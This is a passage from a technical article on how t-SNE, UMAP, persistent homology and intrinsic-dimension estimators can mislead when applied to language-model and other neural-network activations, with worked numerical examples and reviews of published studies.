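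Changing the data slightly is a better test. For each run, the researchers added a little random noise or used a different subset of the points. They then took each point's median position across runs. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patches without much effect on standard measures of plot quality. More noise or smaller subsets tended to preserve neighbours less well but often improved the large-scale arrangement.

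### The dispute over single-cell plots

The strongest criticism of these methods comes from single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after reduction to two dimensions. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets that share no cells, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two sets share about 14 of their 30 cells.

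Chari and Pachter also found groups of three to eight cells that were all about equally far apart. The cells were close together in some groups and distant in others, but both kinds of group looked the same in a UMAP plot. They argue that distortion like this is unavoidable. By one mathematical result, keeping all the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

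UMAP can also distort continuous shapes. Chari and Pachter applied it to a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. None of the settings they tried recovered the sheet, and some broke it into separate pieces.

The best-known demonstration in "The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" used a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, on two measures. The paper concluded that t-SNE and UMAP plots are counterproductive for exploring biological data.

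Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, but argued that the scores measure the wrong thing, since t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve distances. They instead tested how well they could predict a cell's type from its nearest neighbours in the plot. They classified more than 90% of cells correctly with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% with the elephant or two-dimensional PCA. t-SNE and UMAP also kept more than 15% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, while the other two kept less than 5%.

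The cell types themselves came from clustering, which might favour plots that separate clusters, so Lause and colleagues also simulated data with known types. They reached the same conclusion. They agree with Chari and Pachter that the plots distort distances and that researchers shouldn't use them for measurements. They recommend using the plots to form hypotheses, then testing those in the original data.

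This is a good defence of using t-SNE and UMAP to find groups, but it offers little support for using them to find rings. Seven weekday clusters could be in a scrambled order and still score 100% for classification. Lause and colleagues also found that silhouette scores were much higher in the plots than in the original data. They take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a poor standard for judging a plot. The proof by Bergam and colleagues supports a more cautious reading, because t-SNE can produce a high silhouette score from clusters that are barely separated.

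### A case from language models

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* applies PCA and UMAP to activations recorded from GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B as the models processed long passages from books.

Most of the patterns they report don't depend on UMAP. They measured the unusual length of first-token activations directly. They used PCA to show how activations change from layer to layer and to plot the helix that GPT-2's activations form as text position increases. They chose PCA for the helix because UMAP doesn't meaningfully preserve geometric shapes.

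They used UMAP to support one claim, that attention outputs and MLP outputs occupy different regions in the middle layers. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of each layer that processes each token position separately. The PCA plots show the same separation, but their points are averages over many passages, which could hide overlap between individual outputs. The UMAP plots show individual outputs but could exaggerate the gap. Together, the plots are reasonable evidence that the two groups differ, but they don't measure how much.

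The researchers fitted UMAP to 100,000 activations and then plotted 500,000 others, to reduce the risk of overfitting. The new attention and MLP outputs still fell in different regions, which supports the separation. This result wouldn't support a claim about the shape of those regions. When Chari and Pachter passed uniformly distributed points through a UMAP fitted to cell data, the points took on a false structure similar to that of the cells.

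The separation also appeared in every repeated run. The GPT-2 plots were very stable, but in three of the six LLaMA runs shown in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, distant outliers squeezed the other points into a small area. Unusual vector lengths can't explain these outliers, because the researchers used cosine distance, which depends only on direction.

They traced the outliers in one run by checking 15 of the 64 passages. One passage had a single outlier among 90,068 activations, at a full stop after "Russian Pancakes". Another had 137, all at table-drawing symbols and from the attention output of the same layer. UMAP put the full stop's activation almost on top of the symbols' activations, although its cosine similarity with one of them was only about 0.08, so those two were nearly perpendicular.

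Fitting UMAP to 500,000 activations instead of 100,000 made extreme outliers almost certain. The researchers adjusted the settings for a full day without removing the outliers, and they couldn't explain why the outliers appeared.

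## When does persistent homology mislead?

Persistent homology can test for loops in the full activation space, so its result doesn't depend on the plane chosen for a plot. But it can miss a ring when the points also differ in many other ways, and it can report loops in data that has no ring.

### How a loop appears and disappears

The most common version uses the Vietoris–Rips construction, which needs only the distances between points:

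1. Choose a distance threshold and link every pair of points that are no further apart than this.
2. Wherever three points all link to one another, fill in the triangle between them.
3. Find the loops of links that the triangles leave open.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat. Record the threshold at which each loop appears (its birth) and the one at which triangles fill it (its death).

A loop's lifetime, or persistence, is its death minus its birth. A persistence diagram plots each loop's death against its birth, so short-lived loops lie close to the diagonal.

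Seven points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 form a loop when the distance threshold reaches 0.87, the distance between adjacent points. At 1.56, points two steps apart also link, and each set of three consecutive points forms a triangle. These triangles make a band around the hole but don't cover it. At 1.95, every point links to every other point and the triangles fill the hole. The ratio of the loop's death to its birth is therefore 2.25.

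If each point also has a private component of length 3, as in the earlier example, every squared distance between points increases by 18. The loop then appears at a distance of 4.33 and disappears at 4.67, a ratio of only 1.08. The PCA plot shows the same heptagon with or without the private components.

Persistent homology correctly shows that the second ring contributes little to the distances between points. But a researcher who dismissed that ring's short-lived loop as noise would miss a real circular arrangement.

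The ratio also depends on the number of points. Twelve months on the same circle, with no private components, give a loop that appears at 0.52 and disappears at 1.73, a ratio of 3.35. A higher ratio for months than for weekdays is therefore not evidence that the months form a better circle.

### How noise hides a ring

Random noise in many dimensions has nearly the same effect as private components. If every coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation *σ*, each point moves by about *σ*√*d* in *d* dimensions. The expected squared distance between two points becomes

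*δ*² + 2*σ*²*d*,

where *δ* is their distance without noise. As *d* grows, the second term dominates and the ratio between any two distances approaches 1.

In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) tested this on 1,000 points from a circle of radius 1. In 50 dimensions, persistent homology stopped detecting the circle when *σ* reached about 0.2. With *σ* fixed at 0.25, it stopped detecting the circle at about 30 dimensions. In both cases, the noise moved each point by about 1.4 times the circle's radius. If the same limit held in 4,096 dimensions, noise of about 0.02 per coordinate would hide the circle.

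In two dimensions, noise pushes some points into the middle of the circle, so the hole fills early. In high dimensions, the middle stays empty, but noise makes all the distances similar.

The typical distance between points grows in proportion to √*d*, while its random variation stays at about *σ*. The circle's effect on distances shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. With *σ* = 0.25 and 4,096 dimensions, the typical distance is about 22.6. Points on opposite sides of the circle are on average only 0.09 further apart than close neighbours, which is less than the variation of about 0.25 caused by noise.

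*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result for a fixed number of points and a growing number of dimensions. In the Vietoris–Rips construction, loops appear at ever higher thresholds as the dimension grows, but their lifetimes stay bounded. The diagram ends up far from the original, with all its loops near the diagonal.

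Persistent homology is often said to be robust to noise, but the theorem behind this claim is useful only when the noise moves points by small distances. Athreya and Rosen (2025) give this robustness as one reason to use the method in *HOLE*, a tool for visualizing activations. According to the theorem, if no point moves by more than *ε*, no distance between points changes by more than 2*ε*, and neither does any birth or death. But noise of 0.25 in each of 4,096 coordinates moves every point by about 16 units, so the theorem allows births and deaths to change by as much as 32 units.

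Athreya and Rosen avoid false loops by tracking only connected groups of points, which suits their question about how classes separate. Noise still affects the thresholds at which these groups merge, and Hiraoka and colleagues show that the error in them grows in proportion to √*d*.

Averaging 20 independent activations reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5 but leaves the private components unchanged. The calculations above also assume equal noise in every direction, which real activations don't have, so we can't predict when a ring will disappear from the number of dimensions alone.

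### Repairing the distances

Hiraoka and colleagues propose reducing the data with normalized PCA, which keeps a few principal components and rescales them to have equal variance, before looking for loops. They prove that the error in the persistence diagram then stays bounded as the dimension grows, but also that noise dominates the components in this limit. A bounded error therefore doesn't mean that the diagram shows the true loop.

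When Damrich and colleagues tried this method, the rescaling gave no consistent benefit. Keeping too few components removed part of the shape, and keeping too many retained the noise. Researchers seldom know the right number in advance.

Damrich and colleagues instead link each point to its *k* nearest neighbours and measure distances with a random walk along the links. They recommend two such measures, called spectral distances because the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph determine them:

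- Effective resistance starts from the average number of steps a random walker needs to get from one point to the other and back, divided by the total number of links at all points. A correction removes the part that depends mainly on how many links the two points have.
- Diffusion distance compares where two walkers, one starting from each point, are likely to be after a fixed number of steps.

Both measures take many routes into account, so a single stray link across the ring has little effect. It affects the shortest path between two points more, because that path will run through the link. When Damrich and colleagues added ten random links to a graph of 1,000 points on a noisy circle, the shortest paths changed severely but the effective resistances didn't.

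The spectral distances recovered the circle in 50 dimensions at noise levels where ordinary distances failed. They also worked in more than ten times as many dimensions as ordinary distances before failing. On a sphere, which has no lasting loops, they correctly found none. They did less well on a torus, where effective resistance was no better than ordinary distance and diffusion distance was worse.

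With this repair, persistent homology detects the hidden ring but, like t-SNE, doesn't show how little the ring contributes to the original distances. In the seven-point example, linking each point to its two nearest neighbours gives the same heptagon however long the private component is. With effective resistance, the loop therefore always appears at 0.36 and disappears at 0.71, a ratio of 2.

As with UMAP, a small *k* can split the weekday activations into seven separate pieces. The graph then has no path from one day to another, so it contains no ring of days, even if the class means lie on one.

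### Loops without a ring

Some of the loops that persistent homology finds come from gaps in the sample or from a curve whose ends don't meet. These loops can look more convincing than a real ring with large private components.

| Points | Birth | Death | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven on a unit circle | 0.87 | 1.95 | 2.25 |
| The same, with private components of length 1 | 1.66 | 2.41 | 1.45 |
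| The same, with private components of length 3 | 4.33 | 4.67 | 1.08 |
| Four corners of a solid unit square | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Many points along five sixths of a unit circle | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Seven on a unit circle and one at its centre | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

The four corners form a loop only because the sample has no points inside the square. More prompts would fill the gap if the model can produce activations there. The points in the fifth row form an open arc, which might represent a sequence of years. The arc's ends link at a threshold of 1, creating a loop that lasts until triangles fill the middle at a much larger threshold.

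The last row shows how one outlier can hide a ring. The central point links to all the others at a threshold of 1, and the resulting triangles immediately fill the hole. Adding the average of the weekday means as a reference point would have the same effect, and can also spoil a t-SNE plot. If each day's mean had a private component of length 1, the average would link to every day before adjacent days linked to one another, so the loop would never appear.

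Neighbour graphs can also create loops. A larger *k* may link the ends of an open curve, while a smaller *k* may leave holes in a solid sheet. A loop that appears at only one value of *k* is therefore weak evidence of a loop in the activations.

Persistent homology can find a ring in a two-dimensional projection that doesn't exist in the original data. Seven equidistant points have no loop in the full space, because all their links and triangles appear at the same threshold. Projected onto a suitable plane, they form a regular heptagon, whose loop disappears at 2.25 times the threshold at which it appears. A helix is an open curve, but it looks like a closed circle when projected along its axis.

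Projection can also change the number of loops. The folded curve of months in the earlier example is a single loop in six dimensions, but it crosses itself in the first three principal components. With enough points along the curve, persistent homology would find two loops in that projection, as in a figure eight.

### Does a loop exceed noise?

Damrich and colleagues score a diagram by the gap between its longest and second-longest lifetimes, divided by the longest. A score near 1 means one loop stands out. But the seven-point ring has only one loop, so it scores exactly 1 with or without private components.

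To avoid such misleading scores, they set the score to 0 if every loop has a death-to-birth ratio below 1.25. The seven-point ring then scores 0 once its private components are longer than about 1.5 times the circle's radius. The cutoff is a rule of thumb, and the four corners of a solid square pass it even though the square has no hole.

Bobrowski and Skraba proposed a more formal test. They simulated many kinds of random point clouds and found that the death-to-birth ratios of noise loops follow nearly the same distribution after a suitable rescaling. Researchers can use this null distribution to calculate how unlikely a given ratio would be for a noise loop and correct for the number of loops in the diagram. The evidence for the distribution comes mainly from simulations rather than a general proof. The test also needs many noise loops to set the scale, so it is of little use for seven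 class means with one loop.

A researcher can also draw a bootstrap band along the diagonal. They repeatedly resample the points with replacement, compute a new diagram each time, and measure its distance from the original. If 95% of the distances are at most *c*, a loop with a lifetime below 2*c* could be due to sampling alone. But every resample reuses the same noisy activations, so if noise has hidden the true loop, the band can be narrow even though the original diagram is wrong.

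Like PCA, these tests don't use the points' labels, so even a highly significant loop is not evidence of calendar order. The researcher still has to trace the loop and see which activations lie on it.

Damrich and colleagues traced loops in data on gene activity in single cells and found that several long-lived ones were probably wrong. Tracing has limits too, because many different paths can go around the same hole.

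### Tens of thousands of holes per layer

*Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan et al., 2025) counted tens of thousands of loops per layer in language models. The paper linked each prompt's last-token activation to its *k* nearest neighbours among the other prompts and filled in the triangles. It used *k* = 4 because that gave the most holes.

Most of that number could come from the construction. If 8,000 points are each linked to their four nearest neighbours, the graph has between 16,000 and 32,000 links, depending on how many pairs of points are among each other's nearest four. A connected graph with *E* links and *V* points has *E* − *V* + 1 independent loops, so this one has between 8,001 and 24,001 before any triangles are filled in.

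Each triangle can remove at most one of these loops. A triangle forms when two neighbours of a point are also neighbours of each other, so the final count depends heavily on how much neighbourhoods overlap. Even four points linked in a square without a diagonal count as a hole. So a count in the thousands isn't evidence that the model has thousands of circular concepts, and Gardinazzi and colleagues don't claim that it does.

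One method uses holes to study how prompts move relative to one another from layer to layer. It calls a loop persistent if it survives across many layers, rather than across many distance thresholds. This persistence shows that certain neighbour relations last, but not that the hole is large. Some persistence is expected because each transformer layer only adds to the residual stream.

As a control, Gardinazzi and colleagues shuffled the words within each prompt. Short-lived loops appeared at nearly the same rate, so they don't depend on coherent text. For long-lived loops, the peak in the middle layers was higher with shuffled prompts, while loops in the second half of the model tended to survive for fewer layers. The overall pattern is sensitive to word order, but the researchers didn't determine why.

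They also applied the method to the months in Mistral 7B, using prompts such as "Four months from January is" and *k* = 2. A loop at the month token lasted from layer 5 to layer 14, and another at the final token lasted from layer 21 to layer 32. The later loop resembles the circle that Feucht and colleagues found for the answer in Llama-3.1-8B.

A loop in such a small graph is weak evidence by itself. The graph must contain a cycle if every point has at least two links, although triangles may fill that cycle. The loop should pass through all twelve points in calendar order to support the claim that the months form a ring.

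### What a shapeless cloud produces

More recent work compares activations with data that has no meaningful loops. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) studied how activations change when a model learns to be helpful, harmless or both. They fine-tuned four models with one to seven billion parameters and computed persistence diagrams from samples of 160 last-token activations.

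A Gaussian cloud with equal spread in all directions and the same number of points and dimensions produced about 238 loops. Finding hundreds of loops in a language model's activations is therefore not surprising.

The cloud also scored about 5.07 for persistence entropy, which measures how evenly lifetimes are distributed. This is almost exactly the maximum for connected groups in a sample of 160 points (ln 159), so the points merge at nearly the same threshold, as equidistant points would. The fine-tuned models had similar scores, so Malhotra and colleagues relied on changes in 41 summary statistics rather than on one count or score.

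The loops changed most during early fine-tuning. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal, the changes were significantly more concentrated in this early period than when the order of the saved checkpoints was shuffled. This is good evidence that the timing is real.

Simpler measures, including the average distance between activations, detected the same early burst. The change in the loops lasted longer, which Malhotra and colleagues take as a sign that persistent homology adds information. But small movements can also change hundreds of noise loops. A stronger control would move a Gaussian cloud by the same amount at each step and measure how much its persistence diagram changes.

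The evidence for differences between the training goals is weaker. With one run per goal, exchanging the labels doesn't change the separation score, so a permutation test is impossible. Malhotra and colleagues repeated early training with three random seeds in three of the models, and could not distinguish the goals in those runs (*p*-values from 0.92 to 0.998). They report clearer differences at the end of training, but did not test those across repeated runs.

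Sampling choices also affected the result. Using the last 16 tokens of each prompt instead of only the final one largely removed the differences between goals. Treating 64 overlapping samples from the same activations as independent made the results look far more significant than they were.

### Loops or larger activations?

Multiplying every activation by ten multiplies every loop's lifetime by ten. A change in total persistence may therefore reflect only a change in the activations' scale.

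Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, examined this problem in networks trained with some incorrect labels. They added up the lifetimes of the loops in each network's activations and tested how well the total fitted the amount of label noise. After ten passes through the training data, they compared it with simpler measures in five combinations of data set and network:

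| Measure | Average *R*² |
|---|---|
| Average length of the activations | 0.936 |
| Total persistence | 0.908 |
| Largest distance between activations | 0.790 |
| Total persistence after scaling each activation to length 1 | 0.606 |

The average length fitted the noise rate better than persistence did, and it is much easier to compute. The gap widened when Sun and colleagues left out networks trained on completely random labels. The average fit was then 0.892 for length and 0.729 for persistence. These figures come from runs already used in the regression, so they don't measure how well either method would predict the noise rate in a new network.

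Scale explains only part of what Sun and colleagues found. In an image classifier, they compared equal numbers of training images with correct and incorrect labels. After 50 training passes, total persistence was 29% higher for the incorrectly labelled images at one noise level and 37% higher at another. The differences were still 23% and 28% on a measure that doesn't depend on scale.

They then built a Gaussian cloud for each class with the same covariance as the real activations, and measured how much more persistence the activations had than the clouds. This excess did not differ detectably between the two groups of images. The ordinary spread of activations within each class may therefore explain the higher persistence, without any special loops around the incorrectly labelled images.

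## What do intrinsic-dimension estimates measure?

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data. Most estimators use distances between neighbouring activations in the full space, so the result doesn't depend on a projection. The estimate still varies with noise, sample size and the distances at which the estimator works, and it doesn't identify the shape of the data.

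### Dimension from two neighbours

If points are spread evenly, doubling the radius of a neighbourhood multiplies the number of points in it by two on a line, four on a surface, and 2ᵈ in *d* dimensions. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses this growth to estimate *d* from the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours.

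Suppose a point's nearest neighbour is at distance *r*₁ and its second nearest is at *r*₂. If the points nearby are scattered at random with constant density, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius *r*₂. The chance that it lies within *r*₂/*m* of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume, which is *m*⁻ᵈ. The ratio *μ* = *r*₂/*r*₁ therefore satisfies

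P(*μ* > *m*) = *m*⁻ᵈ for *m* ≥ 1.

This is a Pareto distribution. It implies that log *μ* has an average of 1/*d*, so for *n* points the estimate is

*d̂* = *n* / Σ log *μ*ᵢ.

Facco and colleagues fit a line instead. If *F*(*μ*) is the share of ratios no larger than *μ*, then −log(1 − *F*(*μ*)) = *d* log *μ*, so the slope of the line is the dimension *d*. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also gives a shortcut that uses only the median ratio *m*, *d* = log 2 / log *m*.

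The median ratio is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred. Making the two distances slightly closer to equal can therefore greatly raise the estimate.

### More neighbours and larger distances

An older method by Levina and Bickel uses *k* neighbours instead of two. If *T*ᵢ is the distance to the *i*th neighbour, the maximum-likelihood estimate at one point is

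*d̂* = [ (1/(*k* − 1)) Σ log(*T*ₖ/*T*ᵢ) ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *k* − 1. Researchers then average over all the points. Using more neighbours reduces the random error, but the data must be roughly flat and evenly dense as far out as the *k*th neighbour.

Gride, short for "generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator", compares two neighbours that may both be far away. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), which applies Gride to language models, gives the density of the ratio between the distances to neighbours *n*₂ and *n*₁:

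*f*(*μ*) = *d*(*μ*ᵈ − 1)^(*n*₂ − *n*₁ − 1) / [*μ*^((*n*₂ − 1)*d* + 1) · B(*n*₂ − *n*₁, *n*₁)],

where B is the beta function. With *n*₁ = 1 and *n*₂ = 2, this is the Pareto density of TwoNN. Researchers usually choose neighbours *k* and 2*k*. As *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) explains, there is then no general formula for the best *d*, so a computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most likely. For large *k* there is a simple approximation. Twice as many neighbours fill twice the volume, so *d* is about log 2 divided by the log of the distance ratio.

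*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) says that a larger *k* is meant to select neighbours far enough away that noise matters less. But curvature can distort the estimate over longer distances. Suppose many points are spread evenly around a noiseless circle and *k* is a third of the sample. The *k*th neighbour is then 60 degrees away and the 2*k*th is 120 degrees away. Their straight-line distances have a ratio of 1.73, rather than 2 as they would on a straight line, so the estimate is about 1.26. When *k* is half the sample, the angles are 90 and 180 degrees and the estimate is 2, although a circle is one-dimensional.

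Researchers therefore compute Gride at several values of *k* and look for a range where the estimate is stable. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses this procedure to choose *k* for each language model. A stable range is good evidence that the estimate isn't specific to one scale, but some data have no such range.

### Counting directions of variance

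The participation ratio measures how many directions share the variance. It uses the eigenvalues *λ*ᵢ from PCA:

PR = (Σ*λ*ᵢ)² / Σ*λ*ᵢ².

If *D* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is *D*. It is a linear measure, so for a circle it is two, the dimension of the plane that contains the curve.

In the earlier example of seven points on a circle, the participation ratio is 2 without private components. It rises to 3.8 when those components have length 1 and to 5.8 when they have length 3. Seven equidistant points have a ratio of 6. A long random walk has a participation ratio of only 2.5, although it takes every step in a new direction.

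A few very large activations can also dominate the participation ratio. Delisle and Tan found 97% of the variance in one component in GPT-2, so the participation ratio there can't exceed 1.07. TwoNN gives every activation equal weight, so a few first tokens with very large activations would barely affect it.

The participation ratio is also too low in small samples. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025), Chun, Canatar and colleagues derived an approximate rule for *P* inputs and *Q* recorded neurons:

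1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/PR(true).

The term 1/*Q* is there because neuroscientists record only some of a brain's neurons. For a language model, a researcher can usually record every coordinate, so only the number of inputs matters. If the true value is 100, a sample of 50 prompts would give an estimate of about 33, and 500 prompts would give about 83. The rule assumes that activations have similar lengths, but those of first tokens often differ in length from the rest.

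The bias arises because the usual formula multiplies some measurements by themselves and treats the results as if they showed a relationship between separate measurements. Chun and colleagues leave out these products. They report that the corrected estimate stays the same at different sample sizes, both in brain recordings and in a large language model.

They can also remove noise by measuring the response to each input twice and multiplying only values from different trials. Repeating a prompt doesn't help with a language model, because the activation will normally be the same each time. A researcher could use two prompt templates as the two trials, but this would treat every effect of wording as noise.

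### One dimension is not a ring

A line, an arc, a helix and a ring all have an intrinsic dimension of one, so even a perfectly accurate dimension estimate can't tell them apart. The estimators also don't use labels, so they can't show whether the days of the week are in order.

Even if the weekdays do form a ring, the estimated dimension may not be one. If each day's activations form a separate cluster, as in the UMAP example, TwoNN measures the variation within each day, which may come from the wording of the prompts. The estimate could then be 5 or 50 whether or not the seven clusters form a ring.

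With 20 activations per day, an activation's 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours must belong to other days, so Gride's estimate at that scale would reflect distances between days. But the ratio of those two neighbour distances would also depend on the gaps between the clusters, which conflict with Gride's assumption of even density.

### Evenly spaced points

TwoNN can fail even on a simple curve. In *IDEST* (2026), Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix in three dimensions. As the number of points grew, the TwoNN estimate diverged to infinity.

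Each point has one neighbour on either side at almost the same distance, so the ratio *μ* of the two distances is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. The estimate is large because it divides by that logarithm. The Pareto law doesn't apply because it assumes that points fall at random.

The Levina–Bickel estimate was also wrong, but by less. On a straight line with evenly spaced points, each point's neighbours are at distances 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. With *k* = 20, the formula gives a dimension of 1.2 instead of 1.

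This matters because researchers often choose evenly spaced values of a concept. Seven weekday means at the corners of a regular heptagon each have two nearest neighbours at exactly the same distance, so their TwoNN estimate is infinite. The 150 averages for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku have a similar problem, since most counts are about equally far from the count above and the count below. So does a random walk in many dimensions, because each position is about equally far from the one before and the one after. In real data the distances are never exactly equal, so the estimate would be large and arbitrary rather than infinite.

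### Noise makes a curve look high-dimensional

In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested the estimators on data of known dimension before applying them to a small network. The data were spheres of one to eight dimensions, with 500 points in a 32-dimensional space and noise of 0.05. TwoNN estimated the dimension of the one-dimensional set as 18.7. Its estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, and Adly drew no conclusions from the dimension estimates for the network.

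Adly attributes the failure to the small sample, the curvature and the large surrounding space. A rough calculation suggests that noise is the main cause. With 500 points on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points are about 0.013 apart. If 0.05 is the noise in each coordinate, it moves each point by about 0.28, more than 20 times that spacing. The noise, which spreads in all 32 directions, then mostly determines which points are nearest neighbours.

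Gride could probably recover the circle at a larger scale. With *k* = 125, the two neighbours would be about 45 and 90 degrees away. Adding the expected noise to their squared distances gives distances of about 0.86 and 1.47, which give an estimated dimension of 1.3.

This only works if the curve is larger than the noise. If noise in thousands of dimensions moves each point by 1.4 times the circle's radius, the same calculation gives a dimension of about 5. Persistent homology stopped detecting the circle at about this noise level in tests by Damrich and colleagues. Larger neighbourhoods don't help, because no distance is both short enough for the circle to be roughly straight and long enough for the noise to be negligible.

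### High dimensions appear too low

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator on 5,000 points drawn at random from balls of known dimension, with 20 repeats for each dimension. Both estimators gave results that were too low, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension rose. Changing the number of neighbours didn't remove the bias. For a 50-dimensional ball, neither did changing the size of the space around it.

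The reason is that even a point's nearest neighbours are far away in high dimensions. In a 50-dimensional ball, a smaller ball with 1/5,000 of the volume still has 84% of the radius. A point's nearest neighbour may therefore be almost as far away as the edge of the data, where the density is no longer constant. It would take about 10⁵⁰ points to bring the typical nearest neighbour within a distance of 10% of the radius.

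In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) therefore treat their TwoNN results as lower bounds. They started from images of random noise, each with 3,072 pixel values, and adjusted the pixels until an image classifier was more than 90% confident in a chosen class. For the resulting images, the participation ratio was about 3,060 and the TwoNN estimate was at least 500.

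For natural photographs of the same classes, the participation ratio was about 10, while TwoNN gave about 20. The participation ratio can therefore be higher or lower than the TwoNN estimate. It counts every linear direction that a curved surface passes through, but gives little weight to directions with little variance.

Schulte and Rügamer argue that it is wrong to use these estimates even to say whether the dimension rises or falls between layers. Researchers could still make that comparison if the bias were the same at every layer, even if every estimate was too low.

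### Can a layer raise the dimension?

In most studies of neural networks, the estimated dimension rises over the early layers and falls later. Schulte and Rügamer prove that, under conditions most networks meet, the true dimension can't rise.

The proof concerns Lipschitz maps, which never increase the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. Linear layers, common activation functions, normalization and the addition of a layer's output to the residual stream all meet this condition. Standard self-attention meets it for bounded inputs but not for unbounded ones.

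The estimators aim at the pointwise dimension, which describes how the share of data near a point shrinks with distance. If *p*(*r*) is the share within distance *r*, the pointwise dimension is the limit of log *p*(*r*) / log *r* as *r* approaches zero. The argument then takes three steps:

1. A layer sends every input within distance *ρ* of a point to an output within *Lρ* of that point's output.
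2. The output ball of radius *Lρ* therefore contains at least as much of the data as the input ball of radius *ρ*.
3. For a small radius, log *r* is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality. As *ρ* approaches zero, the constant log *L* becomes negligible compared with log *ρ*.

The output's dimension is therefore no larger than the input's. The same holds if the data lie on several separate manifolds, such as one for each class of images.

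Schulte and Rügamer compared this result with estimates from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Pythia-6.9B. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through each model and took the final token's activation at every layer. They applied Gride at six scales, from the ratio of the distances to the second and first neighbours up to the ratio of the distances to the 64th and 32nd. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models. Image classifiers showed a similar rise, even within a single class of images.

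For language models, they also prove that the exact dimension is zero at every layer. A model has a finite vocabulary and each prompt has a finite number of tokens, so the possible prompts can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. The resulting activations can be listed too, and a set of points that can be listed has dimension zero. They don't apply this argument to images, because it is natural to imagine one image changing smoothly into another.

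### What the proof leaves open

Both proofs concern distances that approach zero, but estimators use the distances between points in a sample. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 units wide. Neighbours are much further apart than the strip is wide, so TwoNN gives a dimension of about one. If a layer multiplies the width by 10,000, the strip becomes a square and TwoNN gives about two. The layer is Lipschitz, and the true dimension is two both before and after it. But the change in the estimate reflects a real change in the data, because the variation across the strip was too small to detect and is now as large as the variation along it.

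The proof therefore shows that a rising estimate doesn't measure the limiting dimension, though the rise may still be meaningful. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension, but also argue that such a consistent pattern must capture something about the geometry. They suggest that any future estimator should at least produce estimates that don't rise from layer to layer. An estimator that correctly described the strip at the scale of the sample would fail that test.

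The zero-dimension result has the same limit. If every set of token activations has dimension zero, then the dimension can't rise from layer to layer, whether or not the layers are Lipschitz. A ring of weekdays would also have dimension zero, even if the model placed each time of day at a different angle around it. This is correct, but researchers who call such a ring one-dimensional are describing its shape at the scale of the gaps between activations.

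The result is still a reason not to treat an estimate as evidence of continuity. TwoNN can return 1.0 both for a large enough random sample from a smooth curve and for activations from a list of separate prompts. An estimate of 1.0 therefore doesn't show that the positions between those activations represent anything in the model.

### Why the estimates rise

Schulte and Rügamer traced the pattern to the distances between prompts. In the early layers, distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. Suppose two neighbours are 1 and 2 units away, and both move 8 units further away. The ratio of their distances falls from 2 to 1.11. A median ratio of 2 corresponds to a dimension of 1, and a median ratio of 1.11 to a dimension of 6.6. In later layers, the distances to far neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

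The size of the activation space can't explain the rise, because it stays at 4,096 throughout each model. The average cosine similarity between prompts also stayed roughly constant across layers, at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. But the activations did get longer, and their lengths followed a similar pattern to the distances.

Greater length can explain the rise only if it also makes the distances from a point to its neighbours more equal. If a layer just multiplies every activation by ten, all the distances grow tenfold and their ratios stay the same.

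Adding a private component to each activation would raise the dimension estimate. If each component has length 5 and is orthogonal to everything else, every squared distance grows by 50. Neighbours at distances 1 and 2 are then at 7.14 and 7.35, which corresponds to a dimension of about 24. A layer that adds different contextual details to each prompt could therefore raise the estimate without disturbing an existing line or ring.

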